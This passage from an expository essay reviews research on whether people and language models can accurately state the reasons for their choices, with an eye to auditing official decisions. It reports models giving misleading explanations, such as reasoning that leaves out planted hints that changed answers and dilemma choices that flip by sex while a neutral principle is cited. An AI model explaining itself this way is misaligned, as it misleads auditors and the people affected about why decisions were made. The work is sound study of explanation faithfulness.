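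*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) later reported people making the opposite mistake. Participants were given the outcome they wanted, but through an action that seemed incorrect. They rejected the outcome with very high confidence, and their later preferences changed. They seem to have relied more on what they remembered doing than on what they had wanted. An official who has to defend a decision from a file weeks later is in a similar position, and might well defend the wrong outcome if the file records it.

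### Stockbrokers and doctors

People choosing between stockings or photographs have little at stake, and we might expect experts who make the same kind of judgement every day to explain their choices more accurately. Researchers had already begun testing experts by a different method before 1977. They gave each expert a long series of cases, estimated from the expert's judgements how much weight each factor carried, and compared these weights with the ones the expert reported.

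The results were mostly discouraging. In a 1972 study by Paul Slovic and colleagues that Newell and Shanks describe, 13 professional stockbrokers judged shares on eight measures. The weights the brokers said they gave these measures had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their judgments. Each measure was the most important one according to at least one broker. Experts in such studies generally overstated how much they relied on minor factors and understated how much they relied on major ones.

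British family doctors showed the same pattern. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) asked them whether they would prescribe certain drugs to hypothetical patients, each described by 12 or 13 facts. On average, only four of these facts influenced a doctor's decisions. The weights doctors said they gave the facts matched the weights fitted to their decisions moderately well, but they overrated some facts. Their stated weights were also more alike than their fitted weights, which suggests that they were partly describing how a doctor ought to decide. In one task, doctors prescribed a cholesterol-lowering drug only to patients they thought were at high risk of heart disease, but some withheld it from high-risk patients because of factors such as smoking.

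Harries also found that the weights doctors stated matched the information they chose to look at more closely than the information that affected their decisions. The doctors seem to have remembered reading a fact and assumed it had counted. This is a problem for rules under which officials report what they considered, such as the American credit rules. A loan officer like these doctors could honestly list a dozen factors, eight of which had made no difference.

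Newell and Shanks think the method makes experts look worse than they are. An expert asked how important cholesterol is may answer about its importance for heart disease instead of its importance in their own prescribing. They may also have forgotten how much they relied on it, since researchers usually ask at the end of a long session. In a 2006 experiment by Lagnado and colleagues, people learning a prediction task rated after each prediction how much they had relied on each clue. Those ratings correlated strongly and positively with the weights fitted to their predictions.

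Experts can also recognise more than they can state. In a study by Harries and colleagues, doctors returned ten months after deciding on 130 hypothetical patients. They looked at 12 bar charts of fitted weights, one of which was their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they decided. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, against 25% by chance, so more than half of the doctors still missed it. In the 1995 thesis, Harries had rejected the idea that doctors have good insight that they cannot put into words.

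These studies may also be flawed because they generally assumed that every expert weighs all the factors and adds them together. If a broker actually considers one factor at a time, the fitted weights may be wrong, which would make an accurate report look inaccurate. Harries tested whether this assumption explained the doctors' poor results and concluded that it did not. The assumption mattered more for people choosing homes and films.

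### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with a total of 1,144 American adults. In three of them, participants were deciders, who each made 100 choices between two options described in a table by nine attributes. Two of these studies used homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Deciders had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

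Afterwards the deciders reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts. The first is to choose based on a single attribute and ignore the rest. The second is to treat every attribute that matters as equally important. The third is to consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much.

A shortcut can change the decision even if the weights stay the same. The table below shows the results of four methods for the health board's two sites, with the same scores as before and the same weights (0.5 for access, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for speed).

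| Method | Site A | Site B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh every score and add them up | 62 | 64 | B, narrowly |
| Go by the most important attribute alone | 80 | 50 | A |
| Count every attribute equally | 170 | 210 | B, easily |
| Add up the weights of the attributes on which each site is better | 0.5 | 0.5 | A tie |

A board that reported its weights correctly but its method wrongly could therefore leave an auditor with a calculation that picks the other site.

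The short cuts can be combined, except that a person who uses only one attribute cannot also weigh several equally, which leaves six possible methods. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each person's choices and calculated the probability of each. They tested the procedure on simulated deciders whose methods they knew, and it identified the right short cuts for more than 80% of them. Only about 40% of the real participants used the full additive rule that earlier researchers had assumed everybody used.

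| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation of stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's top three attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Reported the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

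The correlations in the first row are far above the stockbrokers' 0.34, but about half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. The next two rows address that problem and the possibility that people only knew which attributes they had ignored. The figures for homes remain high, but the films figure falls to 0.42, low enough that someone could easily be wrong about which of their main reasons mattered most.

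People were much worse at reporting their method. Only 35% to 47% of participants got every part of it right, though this is clearly better than the one in six expected from random guessing. Before they knew the results, 147 decision scientists predicted a success rate of 36% for homes, which was almost exactly right. They were far too pessimistic about the weights. Their average prediction was a correlation of 0.44, only three of them predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior academics were the least accurate, with an average of 0.32, apparently because they knew the earlier literature best and believed it.

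Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, though some of that spread is probably noise because each person's correlation rests on only nine attributes. Morris and colleagues also tested whether reasoning ability, attention, experience of choosing homes or films, or self-rated insight predicted accuracy, and none reliably did. An auditor therefore can't identify the officials whose explanations are accurate by asking them how well they understand their own choices.

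### What the observers add

Suppose a decider says she chose mostly on size, and the weights fitted to her choices match her account. She may have been aware of weighing size as she chose. But she could also have noticed afterwards that she kept picking the bigger home, or assumed that size matters to everybody. An observer could have reached the same answer in either of those last two ways. If observers identify the weights as accurately as deciders do, asking deciders for their reasons adds nothing to a record of their choices.

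The other two studies tested this with a stronger version of Nisbett and Wilson's control. Each observer was paired with one decider and saw all 100 of that decider's choices, one at a time. Observers then answered the same questions about the decider's weights and method. Unlike the deciders, they earned a bonus for accuracy.

The deciders were still more accurate than the observers. Their mean correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Deciders' stated weights explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. Deciders were also 24% to 35% more likely to report the whole method correctly.

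This counts against the strong claim that people know their own reasons only as a stranger might, but it doesn't quite prove that they know them by introspection. A decider might remember choosing a flat last year, or have a theory about herself ("I'd hate a small home") that a stranger would not share. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and observers close to the decider in age and background did no better than other observers. They propose a more decisive test in which experimenters unexpectedly change how people choose and see whether those people can report the change. Researchers have since run a closely related experiment on language models.

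For homes, ordinary people who had only watched the choices achieved most of the deciders' accuracy. The choices contained more information than these observers extracted, because the fitted weights came from those same choices. An auditor with 100 comparable decisions and a statistics package could therefore estimate the weights without asking anybody. The decider's explanation is most valuable when no such series exists, but researchers also have the least evidence that it is accurate in those cases.

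### Which official decisions are like this?

The homes and films studies made it easier for people to explain their choices accurately by listing the attributes in a table, presenting the choices one after another, and asking the questions immediately afterward. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that most real choices are not presented this way, and that people may be less aware of unlisted attributes. They also warn that people choosing between other people may prefer not to know about their biases or not to admit them.

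The accuracy of a stated reason can also depend on how abstract it is. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who had said how much they valued seven qualities in a chatbot's answers, such as being informative, and then rated 29,347 answers. People who gave a quality high priority tended to favour answers from chatbots that others saw as strong on it. But their priorities did not predict how they responded to measurable features of the text that were meant to capture the same qualities. Features that the survey had left out, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings. Someone can thus say truthfully that they preferred the more informative answer without knowing what made it seem informative.

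Nisbett and Wilson had found something similar when students watched an interview with a lecturer who spoke with a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other, but his accent, looks and mannerisms were essentially the same in both. Students who saw the warm version mostly found these traits attractive. Those who saw the cold version said the traits had made them dislike him, although they had disliked him first and judged the traits accordingly.

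Lending is probably the common official decision closest to the homes study. A loan officer sees income, debts and job history on a standard form, hundreds of times a year. But the officer has learned a written policy, and Nisbett and Wilson suspected that experts who report their weights accurately are often reciting what they were taught. An auditor can test for this by asking a colleague to guess the officer's weights. If the guess is as accurate as the officer's own report, that report adds little to the policy manual. The reason on file may still be useful as a commitment about how the bank will treat the next applicant. It is weakest as evidence of whether the officer considered something like the applicant's address, which the officer may have good reason not to mention.

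Bail decisions are harder to classify. The charge and the criminal record are listed facts, and a judge handles many similar cases. But the judge also forms impressions from seeing the defendant and hearing the lawyers argue, and these are not listed. A judge may be able to report fairly accurately how much a previous conviction mattered, but not how much the defendant's manner did.

A hiring manager who sorts a hundred CVs against a fixed list of criteria is doing something like the homes task, and could probably say afterwards which criteria mattered most. The interviews that follow are more like the job-applicant and lecturer experiments. There are only a few candidates, and the attributes are whatever the manager happens to notice. The manager is often judging whether someone is likeable or flexible, and Nisbett and Bellows's readers could not say what had influenced their judgements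 of those traits. A rejected candidate who asks for feedback is usually asking about the interview, often weeks after the manager has forgotten most of it.

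## How accurately can language models say why they chose?

A language model asked why it made a choice nearly always gives an answer, whereas an interviewer who has forgotten why a candidate lost may admit it. If asked how much weight it gave to access when it chose a clinic site, the model will write a number. But it learned to write by imitating people, so the number might only be what a sensible person would say. Such answers, given after the choice, differ from a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that many models write before they choose.

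Researchers can test these answers by giving a model new preferences and then checking whether it reports them correctly, which psychologists could never do with stockbrokers or doctors.

### Macbeth chooses a flat

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. The team included Adam Morris, first author of the research on people choosing homes and films. They set up 100 imaginary agents, each of whom chose between things of one kind. Macbeth chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each agent a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A negative weight meant that the agent wanted less of something, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

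Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 40 for floor area, and two flats are otherwise identical. On scales from 0 to 1, Flat A scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for area, and Flat B scores 0.3 and 0.4. Flat A's total is −72 + 32 = −40 and Flat B's is −24 + 16 = −8. Macbeth therefore chooses Flat B, the smaller flat with the lower ceilings, which nobody would predict from common sense.

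The researchers fine-tuned both models on 5,000 such choices, 50 for each agent. The examples contained the options and the agent's choice but never the weights. The researchers then gave each model 50 new choices per agent and fitted weights to its answers. The fitted weights correlated with the original random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely learned the preferences.

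The researchers collected the reports in separate conversations. They showed the model another pair of flats, told it to imagine being an agent such as Macbeth, and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it state a choice. They did this ten times for each agent and averaged the answers. The model couldn't infer its weights from its earlier choices, because none of them appeared in the conversation. Its reported weights still correlated with the fitted weights, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

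The models could have got such a result without any self-knowledge, because fine-tuning had not completely replaced their ordinary habits. If a model still leaned a little towards big flats, and also reported liking them because most people do, its report would be right by luck. To test this, Plunkett and colleagues asked the same questions of the base models, which had not been fine-tuned. The base models' reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the fine-tuned models used, so common sense explains very little of the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

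This control is weaker than the one in the homes studies, where the observers had watched the deciders choose. A base model had seen none of Macbeth's choices, so the experiment does not show whether an outsider who had studied them would have described his preferences better than the model did.

The researchers next trained the models to give more accurate reports. They fine-tuned each one on correct answers for 50 of the agents and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. But the researchers knew the correct answers only because they had chosen the weights themselves, and a bank or health board doesn't have such answers for the model it uses.

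A last experiment addressed that problem with 100 new agents for whom the models had learned no special preferences, so each model had to rely on its own ideas about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on the reports for the original agents raised accuracy for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, so it improved reports even about preferences that nobody had instilled. These figures are harder to interpret, though, because a model whose choices follow common sense can also use common sense to describe them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, suspect that this explains why all but the smallest of the untuned models they tested reported their weights better than chance.

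### Beside the human figures

Plunkett and colleagues suggest that their trained models are about as accurate as people, for whom they cite a correlation of about 0.80. The table includes the other figures for people.

| Who reported | Preferences | Attributes | Correlation of stated and fitted weights | After training on accurate reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockbrokers | Their own | 8 | 0.34 | – |
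| People choosing homes (two studies) | Their own | 9 | 0.80 and 0.86 | – |
| People choosing films | Their own | 9 | 0.57 | – |
| GPT-4o | Instilled | 5 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instilled | 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Native | 5 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Native | 5 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

These numbers can't be used to rank people against models, because their tasks differed. The people used their own preferences, many of which were probably ordinary enough to guess. The weights instilled in the models were random, so guessing was useless and the models' task was harder. The models also had to report without seeing any of their choices, while the people could remember the 100 they had just made. But the people had to keep track of nine attributes, and the models only five.

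Another difference is that every imaginary agent added up weighted scores, whereas many of the people choosing homes went by a single attribute, which is easier to report.

The correlations for people and models measure slightly different things. Morris and colleagues calculated one for each person and averaged them, whereas the models' figures pool 500 attributes from all the agents. The models' figures also depend partly on getting the direction of a preference right, meaning whether an agent wants more or less of something. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a reporter who always gets the direction right but picks the strength at random will score 0.75. The trained models may have done better than that on strength and worse on direction, but a single correlation cannot separate the two. The difference would matter to an auditor, because a lender's notice that gets the direction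 wrong is worse than one that exaggerates the strength.

### Naming the attribute that decided

American credit notices need to give only the main reasons for a decision, not a full set of weights. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether language models can do something similar by asking four of them to choose between two options and, in the same line, name the single most important attribute. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each tested with and without extra reasoning before the answer. The options were drugs, public policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option in a pair was better on all four.

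Freedman and Toni fitted weights to each model's choices on 400 problems per theme and used them to predict its choices on 100 new ones. The weights also determine a "driver" for each choice, the attribute that did most to favour the predicted option. The driver need not be the attribute with the largest weight, as this invented example shows.

| | Efficacy | Safety | Adherence | Durability | Total |
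|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Levels by which Drug A is better | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | |
| Contribution | 1.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The total is positive, so the fitted weights predict a choice of Drug A. Efficacy has the largest weight, but safety contributes most to the total because the drugs differ more on it.

The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems, while equal weights on all four attributes predicted 69.2%, so the models did weight some attributes more than others. But the attribute a model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time.

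That figure understates the models' accuracy in one respect. In about a fifth of cases, the fitted weights predicted the wrong option, so the driver was a reason for the option the model had rejected, which the model would be unlikely to name as its reason. If no model ever did, the match in the other cases would be 61.0 out of 80.4, or about 76%. However, guessing would also do quite well. Only efficacy and safety favour Drug A in the table, so someone who knew that a model had chosen Drug A and picked one of those two at random would be right half the time.

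Many of the mismatches also occurred in close cases. Freedman and Toni ranked the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions to the chosen option. The attribute the model named differed from the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest gaps, where the driver was clearest.

The driver is only an estimate, so the researchers ran counterfactual tests on 314 cases where it differed from the attribute the model had named. Deleting the driver from the descriptions changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, and deleting the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. When the two differ, the fitted weights are therefore usually the better guide to what mattered. Some of the changes were probably noise, because any two of a model's answers agreed only about 73% of the time when the researchers reran a problem or reordered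 its options or attributes.

Still, the reports were far from arbitrary. In two versions of the drugs problems, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on the label, and the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases. Accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-5-mini with extra reasoning matched the driver 85% of the time on policies, while GPT-5-nano without it did so 37% of the time on software. Extra reasoning raised accuracy on every theme for three of the four models. It lowered Ministral's accuracy on every theme, although the two Ministral settings were separately trained versions.

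There may also be no single set of weights for a model to report. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of someone's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If someone would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, and both cost the same, that change should be $50. The models' answers to the two kinds of question disagreed persistently, and no single set of dollar values could reproduce them. The models were judging on someone else's behalf, so this was not a test of self-report. But if the form of a question can change the values a model expresses, a stated weight that fits one kind of choice may not fit another.

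### Predicting the next answer

A patient who wants to know what the health board will do next time needs an explanation that helps predict it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured whether models' explanations help predict what the models will do. They tested 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families on seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas.

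Each test began with a description of a case, such as an employee's age, job, pay and length of service. The tested model answered a yes-or-no question about the case, such as whether the employee would soon leave, and explained its answer. The researchers then took a second case that differed slightly from the first (in six of the datasets, by no more than two features). Another model, the predictor, was given the first case and the tested model's answer, and predicted how the tested model would answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. Five predictors did this for 7,000 pairs of cases.

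An explanation has less room to help when the predictor is already doing well, so Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain is 4/20, or 20%, because they removed a fifth of the errors. If they lowered accuracy to 76%, the gain would be −20%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, a gain of 35%.

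All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model that did better than Claude Opus 4.5 (28%). Larger models gave more useful explanations within the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no such trend. No model could reach a gain of 100%, because models do not always answer the same question in the same way. Mayne and colleagues estimated that Qwen 3 32B could have reached at most 78%, and it reached 36%.

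A reasonable explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, so a model that knew only the question and the answer could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. Part of the reason may be that predictors without an explanation greatly overestimated how often a changed description would change the answer, and having an explanation roughly halved that error.

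The remaining tenth can still determine the result in a single case. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there less than two years, while Claude's emphasized that her pay and position were low for her age and education. In the second case, the employee had a higher degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 changed its answer, but Claude did not. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers when they had each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

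All these predictors were models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people, who saw a "robot's" answer to a yes-or-no question and guessed how it would answer an altered version. GPT-4's explanations made people's guesses more accurate too. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the question, and the stronger AI judge gained only about half as much as the weaker one.

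### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations they collected were highly misleading. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose what a self-driving car should do after its brakes failed. The car could carry straight on into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on. It explained that keeping to the current path "is generally preferred over swerving", which puts other road users at risk. When the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

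The stated principle would have given the same answer both times. In both answers the men died, but nothing in the explanation suggested that sex had played any part. The model answered each version only once, so its reversal might have been chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 appealed to a similar principle on the same question and reversed itself in the same way.

Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas. The average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes, and all the Gemma models had negative gains. Official decisions often involve choices between people's interests, so the result is worse for public bodies than the overall average suggests.

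A second case is closer to the refused loan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year. Its explanation gave her job as an executive as the main reason and did not mention race or marital status. When the description changed to a divorced black woman with the same job, Claude predicted that she earned less. Race and marital status changed together, so the test cannot show which one mattered. Across the income dataset, changes of race or sex were no more likely than other changes to expose a misleading explanation. Still, an investigator who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to check whether race or marital status affected the prediction.

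### How a model adds 36 and 59

Even an explanation that predicts every answer can be wrong about how the model reached it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces the calculation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Two paths run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, while the other works out the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. The model combines the two to get 95.

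When asked how it added two numbers ending in 6 and 9, Claude describes the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing it. Nisbett and Wilson held a very similar view of people.

The schoolbook explanation would pass a test of prediction, because anyone who believed it would correctly expect 37 + 59 to come out as 96. Mayne and colleagues present their gain as a measure of faithfulness, but an explanation can improve predictions without being faithful, as the schoolbook method does here and as job length did for the broker who predicted the bank's loans. Comparing stated weights with fitted ones has the same limit. This hardly matters for most audits, since a refused borrower needs to know that the postcode counted for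 30 points, not how the computer subtracted them. It matters more if the stated method and the actual one would give different answers in a case nobody has tried. Anthropic's tracing could reveal such a difference, but the company says that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding one prompt takes a few hours of human work.

### Where an accurate report comes from

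A model may report accurately on a choice without examining it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning their model on Macbeth's choices could likewise have trained it to describe his preferences correctly, without any "looking inward".

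Some experiments have altered a model's internal state directly and found that the model could sometimes report the interference. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think researchers have been too quick to see introspection in such results. They added a condition in which they pushed the model towards an idea only by rewording the prompt. In this condition, four open-weight models often wrongly reported that someone had tampered with their internal state. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual, but not what had caused it.

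To look for evidence inside the models, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the Macbeth experiment with the Qwen3 family and saved copies of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, during training. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the instilled weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, so the reports had become accurate although nobody had trained the model to give them.

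The difference seemed to depend on where the model stored the preferences. The model processes text through 64 layers in sequence, and the later copy stored the preferences five or six layers earlier than the first copy did. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this lets whatever part of the model turns stored information into words use the preferences. They tested this idea on a smaller model that had not reported accurately. When they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

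They then compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that did not, and measured how much each model relied on the same parts to choose and to report. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. This is the best evidence so far that some accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices they describe. But the two groups' scores overlap, so an auditor cannot use the test to decide whether to believe a particular model. The test also covers only simple preferences that researchers had put into the models.

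None of these studies tested the strongest models now available. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the companies behind GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 have all released stronger models since. The newer models may not explain themselves better. Among the Qwen models that Atkinson and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, only the largest came to report its new preferences accurately. In two of the smaller ones, reports correlated negatively with choices, and nobody has explained why. But Mayne and colleagues found that increasing model size soon stopped helping.

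The two copies of the largest Qwen model made similar choices, but one described its preferences well and the other barely at all. A bank that tested only their decisions would have seen little reason to prefer one to the other. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own past loans could easily stop training when the model already decides by its new preferences but does not yet describe them accurately. It would have to test the explanations separately, and test them again each time it retrained the model.

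## Does the reasoning a model writes before it answers show why it answered?

Suppose the health board asks a language model to reason step by step before choosing a clinic site. The model writes that Site A is easier to reach, that Site B is cheaper and could open sooner, and that the savings in money and time outweigh the longer journeys. Then it answers "Site B". This chain of thought looks like the record that decision analysis requires, because it contains the criteria, the trade-off between them and the choice.

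Reasoning written before the answer also has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards, because it can affect the answer. A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and whatever it has written becomes input for what it writes next. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 13 cm, then adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. If it needed the written 13 to reach 30, the text helped to cause the answer.

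The reasoning a model writes before its answer may still not show why it gave that answer, just as a board can hold a long debate after its members have made up their minds. Researchers mainly test for this in two ways. They change the question and check whether the reasoning mentions the change, or they edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models often chose the option in that position, and wrote detailed arguments for it even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the explanations never mentioned the position. The shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right also did not mention position when they explained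 their choice.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

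*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Across 41,832 runs, the share of cases in which a model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Overall rates also differed by up to 12.9 percentage points across three methods of classifying the same cases.

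In some cases where a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the hint may not have affected the answer. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 multiple-choice questions twice, without hints. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports that the model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. An evaluator who had added a hint before the second attempt might have attributed all 16 changes to the hint. Anthropic tries to correct for guessing in later work, but METR doubts that the correction covers every case.

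*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that leaving something out is different from giving a false account. In its experiments, three small models answered each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 reasoning texts mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two. Repetition made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in a visual mark beside the answer. The paper concludes that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its texts will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). The 13% figure is the relevant one for a refused applicant, who sees only one text.

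Their other argument is more persuasive. A hint can affect the answer by changing the reasoning a model writes, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint, and Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's effect passed through such reasoning. Similarly, a loan officer who dislikes an applicant's address might read the rest of the file less generously. The reasons in the officer's note would have helped cause the refusal, but the note would not show why the officer gave them so much weight.

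### Cutting and corrupting the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's written reasoning without changing the questions. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let the model continue from there. It worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer to this question clearly depended on the written reasoning.

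How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies by task. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short and found that having all of it changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on school science questions, most of which the model could answer without writing anything. Replacing the text with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not help. Rewording the text left performance about the same, which suggests that the wording did not carry hidden information.

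Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how difficulty affects whether a model's written reasoning shows why it answered. They took questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there.

| Type of question | Model's usual accuracy | Continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer |
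|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The errors in the mathematics questions were wrong numbers or operations, while those in the other two sets were misleading sentences, so the differences in the table might reflect the type of error rather than difficulty. Jia and Mu therefore swapped the error types. Misleading sentences in the school mathematics questions still led to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, while wrong numbers in harder arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time.

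When the model recovered from an error, it may have ignored its written reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. An AI judge classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of these cases as ignoring the error, depending on the instructions it was given. A low figure in the table therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

A similar problem affects *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, in which Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, deleting a sentence changed its answer 0.1% of the time. But deletions also changed only about 1% of Kimi-K2.5's answers to mathematics problems, even though that model scored 96% with written reasoning and 2% without it, so it needed the reasoning as a whole but rarely any single sentence.

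The highest scores are doubtful too. Deleting a sentence changed 88% of the answers that OpenAI's o4-mini gave on the film reviews. But when o4-mini saw just one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer 1.6% of the time, while random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match it about 50% of the time. The altered text may have stopped the model from giving a usable answer, which the test would have counted as a change.

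The effect of model size is also unsettled. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning for most tasks, while *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham and colleagues (2024) adjusted one measure of this reliance for models' tendency to favour certain answer options, and found that the adjusted measure largely tracked accuracy. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that there is no definitive measure, because nobody knows the model's true reasoning to compare the text with.

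### An explanation or a scratchpad?

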